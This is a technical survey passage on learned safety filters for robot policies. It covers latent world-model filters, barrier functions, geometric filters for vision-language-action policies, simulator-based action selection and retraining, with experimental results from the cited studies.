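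To compare the method with an exact solution, Nakamura and colleagues simulated a car with three state variables that drives at a constant speed and must avoid a circle. One filter received camera images and the car's heading, and another received the true state and the true margin. Out of 250 starting states from which a perfect policy stays safe, the backup policy learned from images kept the car safe from 240, and the one learned from the true state did so from 246. The image-based value function was more cautious. It accepted about 1% of the states from which no policy can stay safe and rejected about 3% of the safe ones, while the value function learned from the true state accepted 5% and rejected 1%.

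These results come from a world model trained on 2,000 runs with random steering. When the researchers left right turns out of the training data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Leaving out failures would be worse, because a world model trained without examples of spills has no basis for predicting them.

### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

A harder simulated task was to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a rule against collisions would have been useless. The task policy's training had already included a penalty for toppling. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, whose critic predicts the probability of failure, using the same world model and failure classifier for both. Each row of the table covers 50 trials.

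| Filter | Lifted safely (%) | Toppled a block (%) | Did neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

With the stricter limit, SQRL toppled blocks in 11 trials and the latent filter in 10, so the two were about equally safe, but SQRL stopped the arm from finishing the task. This suggests that a worst-margin critic is easier to tune, although the comparison includes only one threshold for the latent filter, 0.4, and the filter still failed in a fifth of the trials.

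The real arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The world model was trained on 1,300 recorded runs: 1,000 of random motions, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled. To test the filter, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. The policy therefore never learned that lifting an open bag this way spills the sweets. Without a filter, it spilled in 11 of 15 runs (73%), often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 (27%), and three of these spills were a single sweet. A second policy, trained on careful lifts, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

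The same filter worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It stopped sharp upward pulls on the bag's closed end, slowed sideways movements, and didn't interfere when the person held the bag by its open end.

Changing the bag's colour or using a black tablecloth did not affect the filter, but it failed to prevent spills with stiffer bags from another brand. In one case it intervened before the sweets fell out, but too late to stop them. The added stiffness changes the dynamics but is barely visible in the camera images. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the pretrained image encoder represents the new bags as similar to the original, while the transition network has learned only how the original bag moves. They also state that the method has no formal guarantee.

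### What the camera does not show

A colour camera can show a spill once it has happened, but it shows overheating poorly. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. A filter that used colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one that used only colour images left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

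Ordinary accuracy figures can hide such a gap. A simple classifier on the colour images labelled 87% of the test images correctly, which sounds good, but most of the images were safe. Kim and colleagues instead estimate the *mutual information* between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

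Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is 0 if the observation gives no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label. The estimated ratio was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared.

The robot may not need an infrared camera during use. In a third version, the world model received only colour images but was trained to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still could not determine the temperature, but it had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax. It intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input. The filter trained only on colour images also intervened often, but its backup policy then left the pan where it was. However, the test did not penalise early interventions,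 because the pan was not needed for anything else.

In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, so a spill was visible on camera but could not be predicted from the images. A world model using only colour images put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that led to one. A version with a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

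Kim and colleagues then used conformal calibration to limit false acceptances to about 12% for both versions. This required the colour-only filter to refuse any movement with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow movements with a risk of up to 24%. With a full bottle, each filter let the arm pour in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18%. The colour-only filter could hardly tell a full bottle from an empty one, so calibration made it safe by making it refuse most pours.

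### What the encoder discards

The encoder can also lose information that is in the image. Engineers often train a world model only to predict its own next latent, which it can do well while dropping details that matter for control. If a safe state and a dangerous one have the same latent, any filter that works on this latent must treat them alike, however good its classifier is.

Mootz and colleagues measure how much caution this forces on a filter. They divide the latents and actions into cells, so that similar situations with similar actions share a cell. The *overlap* is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ dangerous ones, it is

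$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose there are three cells. The first holds 50 safe actions, the second 30 safe actions and a dangerous one, and the third 20 safe actions and 40 dangerous ones. A filter that makes one decision per cell can block all the dangerous actions only by refusing the second and third cells, which contain 50 of the 100 safe actions. In general, to accept no dangerous action in the data, such a filter must refuse every cell that contains one, so it refuses at least a share $D_0$ of the safe actions. Refusing only those cells achieves this minimum.

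The bound doesn't apply to a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on cell size, so it is useful only for comparing encoders on the same data with equally fine cells.

Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in the simulated maze described earlier, where a block appears in a random place that is visible only in the camera images. The first encoder came from the planner's world model, trained without safety labels. The second came from the same world model, also trained to predict safety labels. The third was a small separate encoder trained only on safety labels, which left the planner's world model unchanged. The researchers calibrated the filter for each encoder to accept 2% of dangerous actions. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene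 and safe in the other.

| Encoder | Overlap (%) | Scene pairs told apart (%) | Safe actions refused (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97 | 0 | 30 | 39 |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96 | 10 | 32 | 32 |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46 | 86 | 16 | 72 |

The world model's latent retained no information about the block, and adding safety labels to the model's training hardly helped. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without any filter, but 6% of its episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two filters. Those filters were stricter and often stopped the ball early, which left it fewer chances to hit anything.

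When the same kind of classifier received the true state, including the block's position, it refused 26% of safe actions. The separate encoder did better with less information, so keeping the block's position can't fully explain its advantage. The advantage probably also comes from the encoder's training, which had already arranged the latent around safety. The study covers one simulated maze and one world model, so the size of the advantage elsewhere is unclear.

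A separate encoder doesn't have to be trained from scratch. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) build failure classifiers and safety value functions on existing vision networks, and discuss when to freeze these networks or train them further.

*Latent Safety Filters* (2026), by Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, studies when a guarantee about the latent also holds for the real robot. States with the same latent can differ in how safe they are. The *fiber defect* is the largest drop in safety from a reference state to another state with the same latent, and a guarantee carries over only if the filter keeps at least this much extra margin. For linear systems, the paper proves that a finite margin is enough if and only if the safety-relevant information is detectable, which means roughly that whatever the encoder hides decays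 on its own.

In experiments with 60 learned encoders that steered a cart, 59 kept it on its track, so good behaviour was little help in identifying which encoders could support a guarantee. The researchers estimated that a usable margin existed for 29 of the 30 encoders also trained to predict safety, but for none of the ordinary ones. The error of the latent dynamics didn't reflect this difference. The estimates used samples of the cart's true state, so they don't certify any of the encoders.

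### Smaller corrections

The latent filters described so far mostly switch to the backup policy completely, and the safest thing to do with an open bag of sweets is to leave it on the table. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* replaces the switch with a barrier filter, called LatentCBF. It permits an action $u$ if

$$Q(z,u) - \epsilon \ \ge\ (1-k)\,\big[\,Q(z,\pi_b(z)) - \epsilon\,\big],$$

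where $Q$ is the learned safety value of taking $u$ first, $\pi_b$ is the backup policy, and $\epsilon$ is a small buffer for learning errors. The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

The filter can no longer solve a quadratic program, because the latent dynamics aren't linear in the action. LatentCBF instead draws thousands of actions from a mixture of the task policy and the backup policy and scores them all with the critic, which takes about 10 ms for 7,600 actions. Predicting each outcome with the world model took 41 ms for only ten actions, and the graphics card ran out of memory at 50.

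A barrier filter needs safety values that change gradually, but a latent filter's margin comes from a classifier. Its training only asks for positive values on safe images and negative values on failures, so the output is nearly constant on both sides and jumps at the boundary. Most actions then look equally safe until the last moment. The paper proves a limit on how steep the value function can be:

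$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\} \quad \text{if } \gamma L_f < 1.$$

$L_V$ and $L_\ell$ are the Lipschitz constants of the value function and the margin, and $L_f$ bounds how fast the dynamics can drive two nearby states apart. A smooth margin therefore gives a smooth value function. The upper bound doesn't prove the converse, that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin, although the researchers conclude this. The condition is also demanding, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ it fails if two nearby states can move apart by more than about 1% per step.

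To smooth the margin without extra labels, the researchers add a *gradient penalty*. They take random points on straight lines between the latents of safe and failure images, and penalize the classifier when its slope at those points differs from a chosen value. In a simulated car test, this reduced the average largest jump in the margin within a run from 1.2 to 0.17, and the classifier stayed as accurate.

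The critic also needs the right training data. A standard latent filter learns from runs of its backup policy, which may never grasp the bag, so its estimates are poor for the actions that the task policy proposes. LatentCBF takes half of its training runs from the task policy. Without them, the robot moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials in one hardware test. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* trains on runs of the complete filter, so that the training data has the same mix of original and corrected actions as the filter produces in use.

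In the car test, LatentCBF prevented all collisions in 100 runs, and its corrections were 45% smaller than those of a switching filter with the same critic. Part of this difference arose because the gradient penalty made the switching filter's corrections larger. LatentCBF's corrections were about 27% smaller than those of a switching filter without the penalty.

The results on the real arm are clearer. The task was again to lift a bag of sweets, using a policy trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Each filter had 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

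| Filter | Spilled (%) | Stalled (%) | Lifted safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching filter | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| LatentCBF without gradient penalty | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| LatentCBF | 0 | 20 | 80 |

All three filters prevented every spill, but LatentCBF let the robot complete the task more often. With the switching filter, the robot stalled whenever it would otherwise have spilled. LatentCBF succeeded in every trial from the position where the unfiltered policy always spilled, but in only 40% of trials from the position where the policy's grasp varied. From the second position, its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations that the task policy had never learned to handle.

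### Constraints that change during use

The filters described so far have one failure set, fixed before training, but a household robot might have to keep crumbs out of one corner of the table today and another tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image of the unwanted outcome. A state counts as failed if its latent is sufficiently similar to the latent of this image. The value function $V(z; z_c)$ takes the constraint's latent $z_c$ as an extra input. During training, the method uses random images from the recorded data as constraints, so the filter learns to avoid whichever of them is given as the constraint.

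Similarity in a world model's latent space is a poor measure of danger, because two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to safety. Agrawal and colleagues train a small network, the *failure projector*, to map latents into a space where similarity reflects what matters for safety, such as the distance between two positions. They tested the filter on a simulated car with 50 different constraint images. Adding the projector reduced the share of states with unavoidable failure that the filter accepted from 48% to 8%. A filter trained for a single fixed constraint accepted 4%.

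Conformal calibration sets the similarity threshold at which a state counts as failed. The user labels pairs of images as similar or not, and can enlarge or shrink the failure set later without retraining. With the car, thresholds calibrated for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m led to average closest approaches of 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. The guarantee covers only how failures are recognized. Using the same threshold on the value function assumes that this function has no large errors.

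Agrawal and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, replaying 30 sweeps towards forbidden regions. The filter kept the chocolates at the required distance in more than 98% of recorded states. It also handled a forbidden region that lay between two regions used to train a set of fixed filters, none of which detected the danger there. But the projector's training data included the measured positions of the chocolates. Such labels may be hard to get for harms that are hard to measure, which were the reason for using images. The method also handles only constraint images of a kind that the world model saw in training.

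A constraint would be easier to specify with a sentence than with an image. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives the critic a latent that combines camera images, the robot's joint readings and an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". The latent comes from the vision-language part of π0.5, a large VLA policy. During training, the margin is the true distance in the simulator.

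In 50 simulated scenes where an arm had to move a block past obstacles, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. In the first task, a filter given the true object positions let the arm succeed more often but also allowed collisions in 46% of episodes, so the camera isn't the only problem.

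The filter did respond to the words. In scenes with one forbidden and one harmless object, the arm touched the harmless object in 74% of runs towards it, and the forbidden object in 26% of runs towards that one. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the rates were 60% and 52%, so most of the difference disappeared. The filter transferred better in a stacking task, where the instruction named the next block to grasp. It enforced the right order in 80% of episodes with three blocks, and in 82% when two of the blocks had new colours. All these instructions follow fixed templates, and the researchers did not test the filter on new types of constraint.

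A vision-language model might replace the simulator's distances by judging from an image whether a constraint has been broken. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 250 images of failures and 250 harmless images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 56% of the failures and 95% of the harmless images. Qwen3-VL-8B, which supplies ShieldVLA's margins, classified every image as harmless. ShieldVLA prompts it with more specific questions and calibrates the answers, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to check those margins.

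### Planning with room for prediction errors

Instead of correcting a policy's actions, the robot can plan its movements in the latent from the start and keep a safety margin for the world model's errors. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, do this with a method called SLS². Their latent state $s$ includes recent changes in the image encoding, so it also reflects how fast things are moving. A network predicts the next latent state, and a second network predicts a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes in which directions the prediction error $e$ tends to be large. Conformal calibration on held-out data then finds a number $q$ such that the error lies in the ellipsoid

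$$e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e \le q$$

with high probability. By the union bound, setting the level for each step to $\delta/T$ limits the risk over a whole plan of $T$ steps to $\delta$.

The planner computes how these errors would accumulate as the controller corrects deviations, which gives a *tube* around the planned path. A classifier scores each latent for safety. The planned latent's score must exceed a calibrated threshold by a margin at least as large as the most that errors within the tube could lower the score. The whole tube must also stay in the region of latents that the calibration data covers.

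Nath and colleagues prove that the latent state stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that prediction errors during use are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, but a planner chooses its actions deliberately and can reach states where the model is less accurate. The proof also relies on a linear approximation of the dynamics around the plan. The theorem covers only latent states, so the robot's actual safety also depends on the classifier.

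They tested the method in simulation on three tasks with about 35 starts and goals each. The table shows the percentage of runs without a violation.

| Task | Planner without constraints | Latent safety filter | Constraints without tubes | SLS² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm with a forbidden angle | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving a cube below a height limit | 0 | 0 | 31 | 94 |
| Moving a rope past an obstacle | 54 | 37 | 69 | 100 |

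The tubes make a large difference on the last two tasks. The comparison with the latent safety filter is weak evidence of how a well-trained filter would do, because this filter's value function must have been badly wrong. It prevented no violations on the cube task and did worse than no filter on the rope task. SLS² takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds to compute each step, which is slow for a robot that has to react quickly. The researchers also moved a rope with two real arms, but they used the planner without tubes or safety constraints, so the safety margins were tested only in simulation.

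## Filtering the actions of vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is too slow to query for every motor command. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one query to the VLA policy π0.5 took 243 ms, about five control steps at 20 steps a second. These policies therefore output a *chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out part of it before the next query. If the robot executes five actions from each chunk at 20 steps a second, the policy receives new camera images only four times a second.

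The policy's output also depends on random numbers, so the same images and instruction can produce different chunks. A filter can sample several and compare them. Engineers often leave the policy unmodified because retraining a large model takes new data and a lot of computation.

### Correcting, switching and choosing

A filter can correct the proposed action, switch to a backup policy, or choose among several samples.

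To correct an action, the filter has to know how safety changes with every direction of movement, which usually requires the shape and position of nearby objects. The designer must also decide how many actions to correct at once. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies the barrier condition to a whole chunk of actions, so that the corrected motion stays coherent. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, object that a filter acting only on chunks reacts too slowly to an obstacle that enters while the robot is moving. They treat the chunk as a path to follow and correct the arm's joint velocities 150 times a second.

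Switching to a fallback motion requires less knowledge. The filter needs a warning that the proposed chunk is dangerous and a fallback that is safer. *ActFovea* (2026) can slow the motion, execute less of the chunk, hold still or stop. At the end of each chunk, *ForkCast* (2026) either continues or runs one of several predefined repair motions, though it is designed to finish the task rather than to prevent harm.

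Choosing among samples works only if at least one is safe and the filter can identify it. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use a learned model to rank the samples, but a fixed geometric check can reject any of them, so a ranking mistake cannot let through a motion that the check forbids. If the check rejects every sample, the robot stops. If that fails, it backs up, then draws more samples, and finally asks a person for help. In simulation, the system's task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than with the check alone. It was also 3 points higher than with the learned ranking alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

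### Geometric filters

A geometric filter needs only the positions of objects, not examples of harm, so a learned filter should at least outperform it. The main complication is that the robot has to touch some objects to do its job. *VLSA* uses a vision-language model at the start of an episode to identify the object the robot is most likely to hit, and then protects that object.

Park and colleagues get this information from the policy itself. An attention head is a part of the network that assigns weights to image regions, and one head in π0.5 puts most of its weight on the object the arm is about to approach. The filter adds up the weight on each object over several frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. It treats the top-scoring object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object scores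 clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

The filter encloses the gripper and each obstacle in an ellipsoid. For a direction $n$ of length 1, its barrier is

$$h(n) = n\cdot(p-q) - r_p(n) - r_q(n),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the centres of the gripper's and the obstacle's ellipsoids. The first term is the distance between the centres along $n$, and $r_p(n)$ and $r_q(n)$ are how far the two ellipsoids extend from their centres in that direction. If a matrix $Q$ describes an ellipsoid's shape, this reach is $\sqrt{n^\top Q\,n}$. If the centres are 12 cm apart and the ellipsoids extend 5 cm and 4 cm, $h$ is 3 cm, so a flat plane fits between them. A quadratic program then finds the smallest permitted correction, and the robot makes an emergency stop if there is none.

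Park and colleagues tested this on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to the simulated household tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. With static obstacles, π0.5 collided in an average of 82% of episodes across the four groups of tasks, and the filter lowered this to 27%. A simpler filter that received the obstacle's true position once, at the start, lowered it to 21%. When the obstacles moved, however, the collision rate was 71% with the simpler filter and still 27% with the attention-based one. Reading the attention head took 0.8 ms, but the whole filter took 49 of the 50 ms available per control step, mostly to find and track the objects.

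This filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something. Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm with a barrier computed from a 3D map of occupied space. The barrier solves Poisson's equation, which also describes the height of a rubber sheet pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. Like that height, the barrier is zero at every obstacle, positive in free space, and smooth. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the gaps between the points. When the robot grasps an object, the filter adds points on that object too. To keep the computation fast, the filter uses a 3 cm grid for the workspace and a 1 cm grid only around the task. This takes 8.5 ms, compared with 262 ms for a 1 cm grid everywhere.

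The table shows their results on SafeLIBERO, from 1,600 episodes per row.

| Filter on π0.5 | No collision (%) | Task completed (%) | Completed without collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 49.1 | 18.3 |
| *VLSA*, gripper only | 73.0 | 68.1 | 54.4 |
| Full body, without the held object | 76.7 | 52.2 | 38.0 |
| Full body, with the held object | 91.2 | 55.5 | 52.1 |

The full-body filter had a third as many collisions as *VLSA* but completed fewer tasks, so the two are about equal in the last column. In this comparison, *VLSA* got the identity of the obstacle from the simulator. On one group of tasks, filtering lowered the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. Sometimes the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching, and sometimes the only safe route was a long detour, which a policy that outputs short action chunks does not plan.

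In theory, the full-body filter prevents every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions that still occurred to obstacles the sensors never observed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and how the simulator handles contact. They also ran the filter on a real arm that moved a banana through clutter while a person and a ball got in the way. The arm avoided them, but the demonstration did not measure failure rates, and it used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras.

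### Harms that distance does not capture

A robot can avoid every obstacle and still spill a cup by tilting it. It can also press too hard on a drawer it is supposed to close. A geometric filter won't prevent this because it has to ignore the drawer to let the robot touch it.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how common such harms are by rescoring runs on existing benchmarks. They counted eight kinds of violation, including contact forces above 200 N, moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm, tilting a carried object by more than 15°, and letting it slip in the gripper. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. Fifteen policies each completed more than 90% of the LIBERO tasks but broke at least one rule in 18–28% of episodes. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of each policy's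 successful runs broke at least one rule.

More capable policies were not necessarily safer. Among five policies tested together on RoboCasa, the completion rate ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe episodes stayed between 49% and 52%. On LIBERO, excessive forces typically lasted a single control step, so a filter has to predict them before contact.

### A filter with a perfect world model

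A filter could predict forces and tilts with a world model. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured how much this could help by using the simulator itself as the world model. Since the robot was in the same simulator, the predictions were exact. At each query, the filter works as follows:

1. Save the state of the simulator and simulate the chunk that the policy proposes. If it breaks no rule, execute it.
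2. Otherwise, simulate 15 more samples from the policy and take the one that breaks the fewest rules.
3. If all 16 are unsafe, also simulate two fallback motions: lifting the gripper by about 2 cm, and lifting it while moving away from the nearest object that isn't the target. Use one of them if it breaks fewer rules.

The rules cover force, tilt, bystander objects and the arm's collisions with itself, and they mostly use Fan and colleagues' limits. The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points for three VLA policies on LIBERO and for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions. For π0.5 on LIBERO's long tasks, the share rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, although the filter replaced the proposed chunk in only 4.9% of decisions. The completion rate fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0%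 to 81.5%.

Most of this gain came from the fallback motions. Bolla tested π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial and the long tasks. Without fallbacks, the share of safe episodes was 5.8 points lower than with the full filter on LIBERO-Spatial and 9.5 points lower on the long tasks. With fallbacks but no choice among samples, it was only 0.8 and 3.5 points lower, and these differences could be due to chance.

One reason is that the policy often generates no safe samples. When the proposed chunk was unsafe, all 64 samples were unsafe in 43% of decisions on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on the long tasks. The samples all come from one policy, so they tend to share its mistakes. In 106 decisions where all 16 samples were unsafe, drawing new ones helped in only 6%, while holding the arm still before drawing them helped in 66%.

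### Recognizing danger and ranking actions

A real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so Bolla also tested six learned critics. Five used the state and a candidate chunk to predict whether the chunk would break a rule, and the sixth received only the state. All six learned from simulated outcomes for 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions.

A common score for such critics is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random dangerous example gets a higher risk score than a random safe one, counting ties as half. A perfect critic scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. But a high AUROC doesn't show that a critic can choose between actions, as this invented example illustrates. Each cell gives a candidate action's outcome and the critic's predicted risk.

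| Situation | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in free space | safe, 0.1 | safe, 0.1 | safe, 0.1 | safe, 0.1 |
| Gripper beside a glass | hits glass, 0.8 | safe, 0.8 | hits glass, 0.8 | hits glass, 0.8 |

The three dangerous candidates and five safe ones form 15 pairs. The critic ranks 12 pairs correctly and ties on three, so its AUROC is 13.5/15, or 0.90, but it has only learned that being near a glass is dangerous. Beside the glass, where the choice matters, all four candidates have the same score, so a filter that picks one at random hits the glass three times out of four.

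Bolla's critics behaved similarly. Across all decisions, the critics that received the candidate had an AUROC between 0.778 and 0.864, and the critic that received only the state also reached 0.864. When Bolla compared candidates only within the same decision, using decisions with both safe and unsafe candidates, the AUROC of the five critics fell to between 0.551 and 0.560, close to guessing. When the proposed chunk was unsafe but a safe candidate existed, the best critic picked a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice.

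Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. A learned dynamics model scored 0.571 within a decision, and a latent world model scored about 0.45. Cosmos Policy, which generates video of the future, predicted the positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 mm, compared with 5.8 mm from assuming that the objects would not move.

The training data may be part of the problem. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions had both safe and unsafe candidates, and all came from one policy. Ranking improved slightly when Bolla used more of these mixed decisions, but giving them more weight made no measurable difference. *DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to states where the policy's samples differ most. This raised task success by up to 13.6 points over taking a single sample, but the model was trained to predict success, not safety.

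### How exact the predictions must be

Bolla also added errors to the object positions that the exact filter received. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on the long tasks. Part of the loss comes from the rule that a bystander object may not move more than 5 mm. If the error alone puts an object past this limit, the filter counts the rule as already broken and can't detect a new violation. Without this effect, the losses were 39% and 21%.

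Detecting unsafe action chunks requires much less precision than choosing a safe alternative. In recorded decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, a median error of 2.35 mm still allowed unsafe chunks to be detected with an AUROC of 0.95, but it lowered the rate of choosing a safe alternative from 100% to 61%. Random choice would give 28%.

A low median error isn't enough either, because a few large errors can cause most of the harm. A network that estimated positions from images had a median error of 0.56 mm on bystander objects, but one estimate in ten was off by at least 3.4 mm, and its errors on the objects the robot handled were larger. With these estimates, the share of safe episodes was 6.5 percentage points lower than with random errors of a similar median. On the long tasks, a 10% error in friction harmed the choice of action more than a 9 mm error in position.

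All of Bolla's results come from simulation, and the filter is too slow for a real robot. The robot needs a new chunk every 0.25 seconds, but simulating one safe chunk took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, and a decision with an unsafe chunk took 5 to 8 seconds.

### When more samples make things worse

If the predictions are imperfect, drawing more samples also gives the filter more chances to pick an action whose risk it underestimates, as in offline reinforcement learning. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with π0.5 on 60 simulated cases. A simulator scored each sample for safety and progress, and the robot executed the one with the highest combined score. The researchers then gave this simulator wrong object positions, or made its arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

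With exact predictions, increasing the number of samples from one to 75 lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the flawed simulators, the share fell only to 9.1%, and on some tasks it rose. When the robot had to place a banana and the simulated arm was too sluggish, the share went from 40% with five samples to 80% with 50, though each figure comes from only ten episodes.

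To isolate the cause, Khattar and colleagues reused the same recorded decisions with different numbers of samples and considered only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. When the object positions were wrong, the number of unsafe actions chosen rose from 95 with five samples to 161 with 75 samples. A stricter safety rule can't remove these errors, because the simulator predicts no violation for these actions.

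Choosing at random among the high-scoring samples, instead of always taking the top one, helped somewhat, lowering violations from 7.8% to 5.2% with the sluggish arm, but no single setting worked best for every type of error. Bolla's filter has less of this risk because it compares samples only after finding the proposed chunk unsafe.

### Filtering or retraining

Fan and colleagues also used their safety labels to retrain π0.5. They formed 607 pairs of runs from 1,600 simulated runs. Both runs in a pair started from the same state and completed the task, but only one did so safely. They trained the policy to prefer the safe run. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, and the completion rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Bolla's exact filter gained 11.5 points with the same policy on the same group of tasks. The rules and episodes differed slightly,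 but retraining seems to achieve about half as much as filtering with perfect prediction, and it needs no extra computing while the robot is running.

Retraining can cover any harm that someone can label, including force and tilt, and SafeVLA and ShieldVLA also use it for the harms they define. But in this case the labels came from a simulator that reports every contact force, and few real robots can measure them all.

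*Intervention-Robust VLA* has the clearest comparison on a real robot. A robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer with an obstacle in the way. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more of a single kind: more ordinary ones, ones that took varied paths with no obstacle in the way, or ones that went around an obstacle. The filter was geometric, like *VLSA*'s. The table shows the results for π0.5 on the sponge task, with each number based on 20 runs.

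| Extra demonstrations | No collision, without filter (%) | No collision, with filter (%) | Completed safely, with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Varied paths | 80 | 100 | 65 |
| Around an obstacle | 65 | 100 | 75 |

The filter prevented every collision, but the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations could rarely finish the task after the filter corrected its actions. Training on more varied demonstrations solved most of this problem, even when they contained no obstacle to avoid. With unfamiliar obstacles, the two retrained policies still needed the filter, avoiding collisions in only 50% and 35% of runs without it and in all runs with it.

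A filter's effect on task success also depends on the policy. Another VLA policy, GR00T N1.5, trained on the same ordinary demonstrations, completed 35% of sponge runs without the filter and 40% with it. On the drawer task, the filter lowered its completion rate from 70% to 40%.

For a robot that must avoid collisions, the evidence best supports combining a geometric filter with varied demonstrations. For constraints on force and tilt, retraining is currently more practical because the filter that handles them well needs an exact simulator.

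Filtering and retraining may both fail on some tasks. Fan and colleagues found that in four of 58 tasks, even the safest policy broke a rule in more than half of its successful runs. In one of them, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. A filter that strictly enforced the rules might make such a task impossible, and retraining would have no safe successes to learn from. The designer would first have to find out whether the task can be done safely or whether the rule is too strict for it.

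## Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

A learned model can predict a safe outcome for an action it has never seen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The world model's training data has no examples of the car entering one of them. When the model predicts what happens as the car steers into that region, its next images show the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere on the map. World models often produce images that resemble their training data, even when the input is unlike that data.

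A safety filter searches for the action with the best predicted safety, so it tends to select actions whose safety the model overestimates. A backup policy trained on these predictions could learn to steer the robot into the region where they are wrong, because the model predicts a jump to safety there. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu et al., 2022) calls this *model exploitation*.

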